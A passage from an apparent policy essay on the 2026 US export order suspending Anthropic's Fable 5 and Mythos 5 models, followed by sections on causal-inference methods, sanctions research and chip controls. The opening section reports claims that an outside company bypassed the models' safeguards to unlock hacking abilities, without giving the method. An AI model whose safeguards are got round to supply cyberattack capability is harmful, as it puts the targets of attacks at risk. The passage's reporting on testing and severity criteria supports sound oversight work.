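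Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence before it could give either model to any "foreign person" (letter reproduced in News Times, 2026). This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

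Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China. No official had to prove anything publicly first, and access stopped until Anthropic got a licence or the department changed its mind, so in practice Anthropic had the burden of proof.

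The letter did give a reason. Freifeld, who saw a copy for Reuters, reported that Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. But Lutnick did not explain which military uses the models would make possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out. The rule he cited concerns users from particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. It is also uncertain whether letting someone send questions to a model counts as exporting it. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

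Officials, mostly unnamed, and one former official made the government's fuller case. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards and that Anthropic had turned down a request to pause the release. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials attributed the finding to Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and said that it unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

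In these accounts, the only official who defended the order before Congress was Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau. He told a House committee in July that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler considered such a review unnecessary.

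Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, gave a different account. The company complained that the letter contained no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It had seen a demonstration, which in its view revealed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had first asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Another told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable before the release and approved it.

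Most of the public evidence from testing also comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. This is an argument about marginal risk, and anyone with the Amazon report could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. But if the officials were right that the finding gave access to the model's full abilities, the flaws in the report were only a sample of what an attacker could do, and showing that weaker models could find the same flaws would not answer the officials' concern.

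CAISI could have settled this. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate. This does not show what officials had reason to believe on 12 June, because Anthropic does not say when the tests took place.

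On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and allowed it to release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, referring to the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", and Fable was available again the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also stopped more harmless requests. The company had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear what had persuaded officials.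 The public record fits two accounts. If Anthropic was right about the finding, the new filter removed little danger, and the promises probably mattered more. If Sacks was right, the order forced a reluctant company to close a serious gap.

### What a stated standard would have changed

The Atlantic Council analysis proposes that the Commerce Department publish criteria for restricting a model already in use. The criteria would cover which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Before suspending a model, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

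The 30-day limit would have made no difference, because the order lasted 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because officials would have had to state which model was at issue, what the outside company had found and whether it exposed a few abilities or all of them. Anthropic could then have answered in writing, and Congress would have had the dispute in front of it within two days.

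A rule requiring ongoing harm might have blocked the order, since nobody had publicly alleged any. That would please Anthropic's supporters, but the same rule would stop the government from acting on a strong warning before the first attack. A better standard would let officials suspend a model briefly on a credible risk and demand stronger evidence the longer the suspension lasts, because the damage it does grows with time. In June, some of that damage fell on allies. The EU had gained access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe businesses and government users in allied countries that lost access without warning.

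Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating the seriousness of a way around a model's safeguards. The criteria are how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The company drafted the scale after the June dispute, with partners that include Amazon, so a government would want to set its own cut-offs. But the dispute was mostly about the first two criteria, and testers could have compared Fable with weaker models and measured how many kinds of attack the method helped with. If a standard had been stated in advance, both sides would have known that these results would decide the matter.

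Governments can fairly keep some things secret, because publishing a way around a model's safeguards before anyone has fixed it would help attackers. That justifies withholding the method from the public, but not keeping the criteria secret or withholding the evidence from the company that has to fix the problem.

The episode also affects what companies will volunteer. At the House hearing, Kessler said developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the procedure in Trump's June order. That may encourage them to show the government their models before release. But the Atlantic Council analysis warns that companies may stop sharing what they find if disclosure can trigger enforcement, and it recommends review thresholds that do not depend on what companies volunteer.

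According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the White House finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still not public. Chip controls raise the same problem because the government holds much of the evidence about them. A bill in Congress would require it to report on how they are working.

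## How causal inference estimates an effect without a control group

Even if companies and governments released every record they hold, those records would not contain the outcome of a policy that no one adopted, so researchers have to estimate it. Economists and political scientists face the same problem with taxes, wars and public health campaigns, and they have developed methods for cases where a randomised trial is impossible. Difference-in-differences and synthetic control use places without the policy as a substitute for the control group. Bounds and process tracing work without a comparison group. Manski describes all such work as combining assumptions with data to reach conclusions, so the assumptions deserve as much scrutiny as the data.

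### Difference-in-differences

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access late that month. People in nearby countries could use it throughout, so the ban is a rare AI restriction with a comparison group.

Comparing Italy before and after the ban would mislead if something else changed in April, such as people leaving for Easter. Comparing Italy with France would mislead because the two countries differed anyway. Difference-in-differences combines the comparisons:

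effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose the share of Italian programmers who work on a given day falls from 25% to 22%, while the share elsewhere falls from 30% to 29%. The estimated effect is −3 − (−1), or −2 percentage points. This estimate is right only if the Italian share would also have fallen by 1 point without the ban, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because nobody sees what would have happened without the ban, but it is more believable if the two shares moved together beforehand.

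Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the last Monday to Thursday before the ban with the first Monday to Thursday after it, and recorded whether each user did any productive work on each day. Leaving out some adjustments for weekdays and trends, their equation was:

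Y = β × D + user effect + day effect + error

Y is 1 if the user worked that day and 0 if not. D is 1 for Italian users after the ban and 0 for everyone else. The user effect removes lasting differences between people, and the day effect removes changes that affected everyone on that date. β is the effect of the ban.

Users worked on about 23% of days. The ChatGPT ban raised this by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the effect cannot be distinguished from zero. On the first two business days of the ban, less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to work than they would have been without it. The effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted a larger share of the changes these users proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing novices down, though they cannot rule out that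 ChatGPT was simply a distraction. They found almost no effect when they repeated the analysis for an imaginary ban a week earlier and for the week before Easter 2022, so the season probably does not explain the result.

The same two researchers had first reported a quite different result in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which the 2024 paper replaced. They studied about 8,000 users and counted releases, which are finished versions of software. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Broader measures of the same people's output showed no clear change.

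Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a third answer in *Beyond Code*. They tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%, and novices had gained the most from having it. They argue that four days is too short a window for software because development goes through cycles of design, testing and feedback. That is a fair criticism, but a longer window needs a stronger assumption, because more can happen in Italy over four months that does not happen in France.

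People could also get around the ban. Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, jumped within days, and other AI coding tools stayed available. These studies therefore estimate the effect of an avoidable ban on one product. None of them measured whether the ban protected anyone's privacy, which was its purpose.

### Synthetic control

Sometimes no single place resembles the one with the policy. Californians were already smoking less than other Americans, and cutting down faster, when they voted for Proposition 99 in November 1988. The measure raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller estimated its effect by comparing California with a weighted average of other states, constructed to resemble it.

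They began by discarding states that had run similar programmes or raised their own cigarette taxes steeply, which left 38. They then looked for the weighted average of those states that best matched California before 1989 on cigarette prices, income, beer drinking, the share of young people and past cigarette sales. No weight could be negative, and the weights had to add up to one. A computer search gave:

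synthetic California = 0.334 × Utah + 0.234 × Nevada + 0.199 × Montana + 0.164 × Colorado + 0.069 × Connecticut

In 1988 cigarette sales were 90 packs per person in the real California and 92 in the synthetic one, compared with an average of 114 across the 38 states. After 1988 sales in the real and synthetic Californias diverged, and the difference between them is the estimated effect. It averaged almost 20 packs per person a year, a fall of about 25%, and reached about 26 packs by 2000. An earlier study compared California with the rest of the country, including states that copied its programme, and found a fall of about 14 packs by 1997. Abadie and colleagues estimated a fall of 24 packs for that year.

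They checked the result with a placebo test. For each of the 38 other states, they pretended that the state had adopted the programme, built a synthetic version of that state, and compared the size of the gap after 1988 with its size before, so that a state the method fitted badly from the start would not seem to show an effect. California's squared gap was about 130 times larger after 1988, the biggest increase of the 39 states. If the programme had done nothing and each state were equally likely to have the biggest increase, the probability of it being California would be 1/39, or 2.6%. That is the smallest probability the test can give with 39 states. With five comparison countries, it could not go below 1/6, however large the policy's effect.

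Later work supports the direction of the effect more firmly than its size. Abadie and Shang (2026), in *Synthetic Control*, used an exact method to find the best weights and got nearly the same weights as the original. The variants in *A L-infinity Norm Synthetic Control Approach* (2025) all show a fall in smoking, but *Robust Synthetic Control* (2017) suggests that the original method may have overstated it. The correction in *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method* (2019) hardly changes the estimate, but the result is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

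The method fails for a place at the edge of the range. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales per person of the states compared, so no average of the others could reproduce it, and its synthetic version fitted very badly. China in 2022 was in a similar position. Only the United States was clearly ahead of it in AI, so an average of other countries could match it only by including the country that imposed the chip controls. The method can work for a single country if there are similar countries to compare it with. Abadie and Shang also estimate what German reunification did to West Germany's income, using a mixture of Austria, Switzerland, Japan, the United States and Australia.

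### Bounds

Manski's approach, partial identification, first works out what can be learned from the data under the weakest assumptions available. Suppose an agency asks 1,000 companies whether chip controls delayed a project. Only 700 answer, and 280 of them say yes. The true share of companies with delays is between 28%, if none of the other 300 had delays, and 58%, if all of them did. The agency could report 40% by assuming that the companies that did not answer resemble those that did, but delayed companies may be more likely to answer. Asking 10,000 companies would not narrow the range if 30% of them still did not answer.

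An outcome under a policy that nobody adopted is like an answer nobody gave. Say the best models of one country are 7 months behind another's after a restriction, and everyone accepts that without it the gap would have been somewhere between 0 and 9 months. The effect on the gap is the difference:

7 − 9 = −2 months, and 7 − 0 = +7 months

The restriction may have narrowed the gap by as much as 2 months or widened it by as much as 7. Testing the models on a hundred more benchmarks would make the 7-month figure more precise, but it would not narrow the range of estimates for what the gap would have been without the restriction.

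Stronger assumptions narrow the range of possible effects. If a restriction cannot help its target, the effect lies between 0 and 7 months. If the gap would otherwise have stayed at its earlier 3 months, the effect is exactly 4 months. Manski calls this tradeoff the "Law of Decreasing Credibility": the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference. Many critics of the chip controls would reject the first assumption because they think scarcity taught Chinese engineers to be efficient.

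A range that includes zero still rules out some claims. For example, nobody who accepts these figures can say that the restriction set the country back by a year. The weak point is the choice of 0 and 9, which somebody has to justify.

### Process tracing

Political scientists often study events that happened once, such as a war or a revolution, and look for evidence inside the case itself. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts such evidence by what it can prove. Failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation, but passing does little to confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing does not refute it. Collier also describes weaker clues and the rare evidence that settles a case by itself.

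If chip controls slowed Moonshot, the company must at least have been short of computing power, and its halt to new subscriptions suggests that it was. But a company with a hit product can run short of chips even where no controls apply, so passing this hoop test proves little. A smoking gun would be an internal memo cancelling a larger training run because the company could not get restricted chips. Outsiders might never see such a memo even if the controls did slow the company.

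To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a judge starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the controls slowed Moonshot. A shortage would be 95% likely if they had and 60% likely if they had not. The memo would be 20% likely to turn up if they had and 2% likely if they had not.

| Test | Judge's estimate if the evidence appears | Judge's estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|
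| Shortage of chips (hoop test) | 61% | 11% |
| Cancelled training run (smoking gun) | 91% | 45% |

These figures depend on background knowledge, which people can disagree about. Collier's example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer dies from a savage blow and one suspect is a timid man. If timid men never kill savagely, he fails a hoop test and is ruled out, but if they seldom do, the clue only makes his guilt less likely.

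Nina Tannenwald's 1999 study, which Collier discusses, applies the method to something that did not happen, the American use of nuclear weapons after 1945. Tannenwald argued that horror at the atomic bombings of that year grew into a taboo that helped keep American leaders from using the weapons in later crises, and weighed the taboo against rival explanations. Official documents, memoirs and biographies could show what people felt and what officials considered, but not what a president would have done without the taboo.

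According to *The logic of process tracing tests in the social sciences*, such tests can help to establish that an initial event took place, that an outcome followed and that the event caused it. With chip controls, the outcome is hard to establish because no one can observe how much faster a lab would have progressed without them. Records might show that the controls prevented Moonshot from doing a training run, but not how many months of progress it lost or whether its engineers made up the loss by finding a more efficient method.

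### Why AI policy is difficult for all four

Any method that uses other places for comparison requires that the policy not affect those places. Economists call a breach of this condition interference. Nevada made up almost a quarter of synthetic California, and Californians could buy cheaper cigarettes there. Those purchases would raise Nevada's sales, and so raise the estimate of what Californians would have smoked without the policy. Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, found signs of such spillovers and, after allowing for them, estimated a smaller effect in the first four years.

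A policy aimed at one rival usually affects the other too, which is called interference. Suppose chip controls slow China by 3 months and also speed up American companies by 2, because more chips are available to them. The gap grows by 5 months, and someone who used the United States as the comparison for China would conclude that the controls slowed China by 5 months. If the controls instead slowed American companies, because lost sales in China held back American chip research, the same method would understate the effect. The 5-month figure may be enough for a policymaker who cares only about the American lead, but the unit being studied is then the pair of countries, and there is no second pair to compare it with.

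Researchers can drop the places affected by spillovers, but these are often the ones most like the place under study. In one of Cao and Dowd's simulations, where the true effect was 5, using only unaffected places gave a typical error of about 1.1 when those places were close matches and 3.8 when they were not. With their correction, the errors were about 1.2 and 1.5, respectively. However, the correction requires researchers to know which places the spillovers could have reached, and nobody has a reliable list of the countries that American chip policy left unaffected.

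Firms also act before a rule takes effect. The Italian ban was useful to researchers because it was sudden, whereas New York's RAISE Act gives developers a year to adapt. Suppose a company normally buys 100 chips a month and a new rule will cut that to 80. If it stockpiles 30 extra chips in the month before the rule starts and buys 30 fewer in the month after, its purchases fall from 130 to 50. That drop of 80 is four times the real effect of 20. Meanwhile, its models may keep improving as before, which makes the rule look useless. Abadie and colleagues recommend treating the policy as starting when people could first react to it. That works if there was a clear moment when they could, but companies may adjust gradually as rumours and drafts circulate.

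Several policies often take effect together. The California estimate covers the tax, the advertising and the local smoking bans that followed, and does not separate their effects. Export controls have changed repeatedly since 2022, while Chinese companies and officials have responded with their own measures. Process tracing can separate causes that exclude each other, as when only one suspect can be the murderer. But *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) notes that some explanations are "coincident", meaning that each contributes independently, so proving one does not test the other. Evidence that Chinese laboratories lacked chips would not show that domestic subsidies made no difference.

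Finally, the outcome that matters may lie years ahead. Abadie and colleagues stopped after twelve years, partly because they thought such a prediction could plausibly extend only about a decade. A pause in AI development is meant to prevent a disaster that may be much further off, or may never come. Until then, researchers can't observe the outcome either with or without the pause. If the chance of disaster could be anywhere from 0 to 20% in either case, the effect of the pause lies between −20 and +20 percentage points, a range that doesn't show whether the pause helps or harms. Researchers can measure something sooner, such as how much safety research laboratories complete during a pause, but they must then assume a link between that and the disaster.

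### Which claims the methods can support

The methods work best for estimating what a limited restriction does to many people over weeks or months. If one country blocks a hosted AI product while its neighbours keep it, difference-in-differences can estimate the change in work, prices or fraud. Manski objects that such estimates lack policy relevance because they describe whoever happened to be subject to the policy. His objection seems too severe for a government considering a similar short ban, but how a ban affected Italian programmers in 2023 is a poor guide to the effects of withdrawing the much stronger models of 2026.

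If the records are available, process tracing can support the claim that a policy reached a particular company and changed what it did. It can also refute an explanation that depends on a shortage that never happened. Bounds can show that an extreme claim contradicts what both sides already accept.

None of these methods can give a single credible figure for how far chip controls have set back Chinese AI as a whole, or for how much harm came from releasing a model's weights worldwide on one day. Nor can they show that a pause prevented a catastrophe. If the law required supporters of chip controls to prove how many months the controls had delayed China, or opponents to prove that the controls had caused no delay, whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. Either side could meet a standard that required a defensible range and records of what particular companies did differently.

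## What research on economic sanctions learned about judging success

Governments impose economic sanctions to make another government change its behaviour, and nobody can see what that government would have done without them. Researchers have argued for decades about how often sanctions succeed. Their estimates range from about 5% to almost 60%, partly because researchers count different episodes and require different proof of success.

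### Scoring each episode

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases between 1914 and 2000, scored as 204 episodes because some cases had several targets, phases or goals. Each episode has two scores from 1 to 4. The result score measures how far the country imposing the sanctions, called the sender, got what it wanted. The contribution score measures how much the sanctions helped, where 2 means little or not at all and 3 means substantially. An episode counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. Both scores therefore have to be at least 3, since 2 × 4 is 8.

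By this test, 70 of the 204 episodes, or 34%, were successes. Sanctions with modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded 51% of the time, while those meant to stop a minor military adventure succeeded only 21% of the time. According to the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), both optimists and sceptics cited the study to support their views.

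On the result score alone, the success rate would be 54%. The published rate is lower only because of the contribution score, which is a judgment about what would have happened without sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues relied heavily on earlier scholars' conclusions about each episode, and they acknowledge that this involved a good deal of subjective evaluation. Someone who accepted every result score but none of the contribution scores could put the success rate anywhere from 0 to 54%.

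### Pape's recoding

The 1990 edition of the same study had also reported a rate of 34%, with 40 successes in 115 cases. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40. He accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, if the sanctions or the threat of them came before the concession, and if there was no more credible explanation for it. Five cases met these conditions. Pape attributed 18 of the others to force, found no meaningful concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes and judged three indeterminate. After removing cases that did not belong in the study, he put the success rate at 5 in 85, or about 6%.

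Some of these corrections are hard to dispute. India imposed sanctions on the state of Hyderabad in 1948, then conquered it in four days. The 2007 edition lowers Hyderabad's score to 8, so it no longer counts as a success. But Hufbauer and colleagues still count as successes nearly all the other cases that Pape attributed to force.

The Suez crisis is one disputed case. British and French troops invaded Egypt on 5 November 1956, accepted a ceasefire the next day and agreed in early December to leave. Hufbauer and colleagues give American pressure on Britain a score of 12, because the United States threatened to cause a currency crisis by denying Britain credit. Pape attributes the withdrawal to the Soviet Union, which had threatened both countries with nuclear attack. On 7 November the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, sent President Dwight Eisenhower a secret telegram about the danger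 of a major war with the Soviets, without mentioning economic pressure. Harold Macmillan, then Britain's finance minister, later claimed to have told the cabinet that the country had lost $280 million of its reserves in a week, but Treasury records show a loss of $85 million.

Pape's evidence is stronger on the ceasefire than on the withdrawal. By his own account, the United States blocked Britain's access to International Monetary Fund money later in November to make it withdraw faster. He discounts this because the main crisis was over. Someone who thinks the goal was to get the troops out could accept all his facts and still credit the sanctions. Eden's telegram is also imperfect evidence of his motive, since he might not have wanted to tell the American president that American pressure had worked.

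Rhodesia is a better case for Pape. Its white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965, came under British and then United Nations sanctions, and gave up power in 1979. Hufbauer and colleagues score this as 12 too. Pape points out that the economy grew by almost 8% a year from 1967 to 1974 despite the sanctions. It declined later, when the government was drafting up to half of the white workforce to fight guerrillas. The number of guerrillas grew from under 100 in the early 1970s to 50,000 by late 1979. The war is the main explanation, but sanctions may also have contributed, because nobody knows how much longer the government could have paid for the war if it had been able to trade freely.

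Pape's rules put the burden of proof on the claim that sanctions worked when a target gave way long after they began but soon after a military threat. Pape assumes that force was the cause unless credible statements by the target's leaders show otherwise, so unclear cases of this kind do not count as successes for sanctions. Pape reversed the burden in one case, in which South Korea dropped a plan to buy a nuclear reprocessing plant under American and Canadian pressure. Pape calls South Korea's reasons "quite unclear" but credited the sanctions because there was no firm documentation of another cause.

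Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied in 1998 that they had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether sanctions alone caused it. Pape defended the recoding in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Pape's test suits a government that hopes sanctions will make war unnecessary, while the contribution score suits one deciding whether to add sanctions to other pressure.

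### Threats that never become sanctions

Both counts consist almost entirely of sanctions that a government imposed, so they are vulnerable to a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the observed cases are not typical of all cases. Suppose a sender threatens two countries with sanctions that would do 10 units of harm to each. The first country would lose 4 units by giving way, and the second would lose 30. If both believe the threat, the first gives way and the sender never imposes sanctions on it. The second refuses and suffers the sanctions. A researcher who lists only imposed sanctions finds one failure and no successes, although the threat worked on one of the two countries.

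In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) explains why imposed sanctions are mostly the hard cases. If both sides knew each other's intentions and could divide the issue however they liked, a sender would either make no threat or get its way by threatening, and sanctions would never be imposed. They are imposed because a target may think the sender is bluffing, the sender may misjudge the target, the demand may be all or nothing, or both may fear that giving way now will weaken them in later disputes.

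To test this, Drezner needed threats that left a record. Governments often keep threats over security matters secret, but American law requires officials to follow formal steps in disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules. Drezner used data that other researchers had collected on 195 such episodes and counted how often the target made significant concessions:

| Type of dispute | Successes when the US only threatened | Successes when the US imposed sanctions |
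|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The success rate of sanctions is 42% if only imposed sanctions are counted and 59% if threats are included. Hufbauer and colleagues found a similar pattern, though they had only 11 threats, nine of which succeeded.

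These figures do not show that threats caused the concessions. Hufbauer and colleagues call their nine successes "easy victories" against targets that were probably ready to change anyway. If a country had already planned to tighten its fishing rules, a threat demanding that change would count as a success in Drezner's data. Counting threats corrects the list of cases, but it does not show what the targets would have done without them. Drezner also notes that the bias may run the other way, because senders may not make threats they expect to fail, and those cases leave no record either. Most of Drezner's evidence comes from the kind of dispute that Pape excluded, where much less is at stake than territory or a regime's survival.

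Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and others built a larger record, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset (TIES), which lists 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 and includes threats that ended without sanctions. It distinguishes cases where the target gave way from those where the sender backed down, the two negotiated a settlement or neither moved. It also separates outcomes reached before sanctions began from those reached after. The success rate in TIES therefore depends on whether a negotiated settlement counts as a success. *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reported an academic consensus that sanctions bring some meaningful change in the target's behaviour about 40% of the time.

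Records of AI regulation could have the same gap. If a developer adds safeguards because a regulator threatened to block a release, a list of blocked releases will not include that case.

### Economic damage and political success

Researchers can estimate the economic damage from sanctions much better than their political effect, because they can compare a sanctioned economy with others. In 2017 the economist Orkideh Gharehgozli estimated how much the tightening of sanctions from 2011 had reduced Iran's output. She used synthetic control, which compares a country with a weighted average of other countries. After three years, Iran's output was more than 17% lower than that of the comparison group. The figure may include some effects of Iran's own policies, such as the steep cut in energy subsidies that began in December 2010. It is also too large if the comparison countries gained oil customers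 that Iran lost.

In a 2023 study, Dario Laudati and Hashem Pesaran instead used daily newspaper coverage to measure the intensity of sanctions on Iran, then estimated how its economy responded. The economy grew by about 3% a year between 1989 and 2020, and they concluded that it could have grown by 4% to 5% without sanctions. Both studies found serious harm, but they cover different periods and measure different things, so neither confirms the other's estimate.

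Neither estimate shows whether the sanctions changed Iran's nuclear policy. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran's economy shrank again. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, when the agreement allowed 3.67%. Iran may have conceded under severe economic pressure the first time and not the second because the terms had changed. The 2015 agreement let it keep some enrichment, and the American demands of 2018 did not. Iran had also elected a more conciliatory president in 2013, so even the 2015 concession has more than one explanation.

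Other cases show only a loose connection between economic damage and compliance. Iraq lost about 48% of its national product under sanctions in the early 1990s and had not given in when Pape wrote. The sanctions over Suez, which Hufbauer and colleagues count as a success, cost the target about 0.3%. Hufbauer and colleagues found that average costs, leaving out Iraq, were twice as high in successes as in failures, but Pape found no significant relationship after recoding the cases. Bapat and colleagues (2013) tested many proposed explanations of success on the TIES data, and a high cost to the target was one of the few that held up however they set up the analysis. Damage probably makes compliance somewhat more likely but is not enough to ensure it.

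Damage also counts against a policy. CEPR's *The Human Consequences of Economic Sanctions* reviewed earlier studies and found remarkable agreement that sanctions seriously worsen living conditions for most people in target countries. A government that treats damage as proof of success therefore counts some of the policy's harm as a benefit.

### Official reviews

Governments have been slower than researchers to separate the economic damage sanctions do from whether they achieve their policy goals. The Center on Law and Security's *The New Tools of Economic Warfare* (2016) argued that the methods for judging American sanctions had not kept pace with the sanctions themselves. In October 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Treasury, State and Commerce departments assessed how sanctions affected particular targets, for instance by estimating economic losses, but not how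 well sanctions achieved broader policy goals. Officials said that it was hard to isolate the effect of sanctions from other factors, that the goals kept changing, and that no rule required such an assessment.

Although success is hard to judge without a control group, officials could still have written down the goal and what they expected to happen without sanctions before they began. In its October 2021 review, the Treasury recommended tying each new measure to a clear policy objective. It noted that the number of people, companies and other targets under its sanctions had risen from 912 in 2000 to 9,421, but it did not estimate how often sanctions had achieved their objectives.

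### Conventions and remaining disputes

The sanctions on Iraq show why a government has to set its goal in advance. Hufbauer and colleagues score the sanctions separately for each aim. They give them 2 out of 16 for getting Iraq out of Kuwait, 1 for removing Saddam Hussein, and 9, which counts as a success, for limiting Iraq's military potential. A government that could choose its goal afterwards could pick the last one and call the sanctions a success.

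Researchers also increasingly accept that a success rate means little without an alternative to compare it with. Baldwin's *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* separates whether sanctions work from whether a government should use them. Suppose a goal is worth 100 units. Sanctions with a 10% chance of achieving it at a cost of 3 units have an expected gain of 7. Military action with a 70% chance and a cost of 80 units has an expected loss of 10. The sanctions are the better choice even though they will probably fail. Pape's low success rate, if correct, is therefore a reason to expect little from sanctions, but it doesn't justify abandoning them without a comparison of costs.

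Researchers still disagree about what counts as a goal. Baldwin argued in an earlier book that harming a target that refuses to comply is a partial success. Pape objects that sanctions could then never fail, so no evidence could count against them. Hufbauer and colleagues judge sanctions by their effect on the target and leave out benefits such as satisfying voters at home or deterring other governments, which they consider very hard to measure. This can make a useful sanction look like a failure, but if researchers simply accepted politicians' claims about these benefits, they would count almost any sanction as a success.

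Researchers also disagree about whether to count measures that are not meant to win a concession. Pape treats strategic embargoes, which deny an opponent particular goods to delay improvements in its military capabilities, as a separate category. Hufbauer and colleagues include Western controls on technology sales to the Soviet bloc and score them 6, judging that the West partly got its way but that the controls contributed little. Pape would measure such a policy by the capability the opponent loses. American officials presented the 2022 chip controls mainly as an embargo of this kind, so the rate at which sanctions win concessions is a poor guide to whether those controls work.

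## Chip export controls and what has been measured

The United States has used chip controls to deny China different things at different times, so whether they have worked depends partly on which aim one considers. Researchers have measured the effects on trade fairly well and the effects on companies and chip factories less well. They have the least evidence about the effect on Chinese AI models, which people argue about most.

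### From one Dutch machine to rented computing power

In 2018 American officials began urging the Netherlands to stop ASML, a Dutch company, from selling its most advanced lithography machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on chips. Only ASML makes them, and each costs more than $100 million. The Dutch government blocked the sale, and SMIC did not get the first machine it would otherwise have had in 2019. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller describes the effort to stop the sale as part of a campaign to keep China technologically behind.

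The Commerce Department also added Chinese companies to its Entity List. American firms need a licence to send certain goods to anyone on the list, and the department usually refuses to grant one. It listed Huawei in 2019 for breaking American sanctions on Iran, and later SMIC for its links to the Chinese military (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, 2024).

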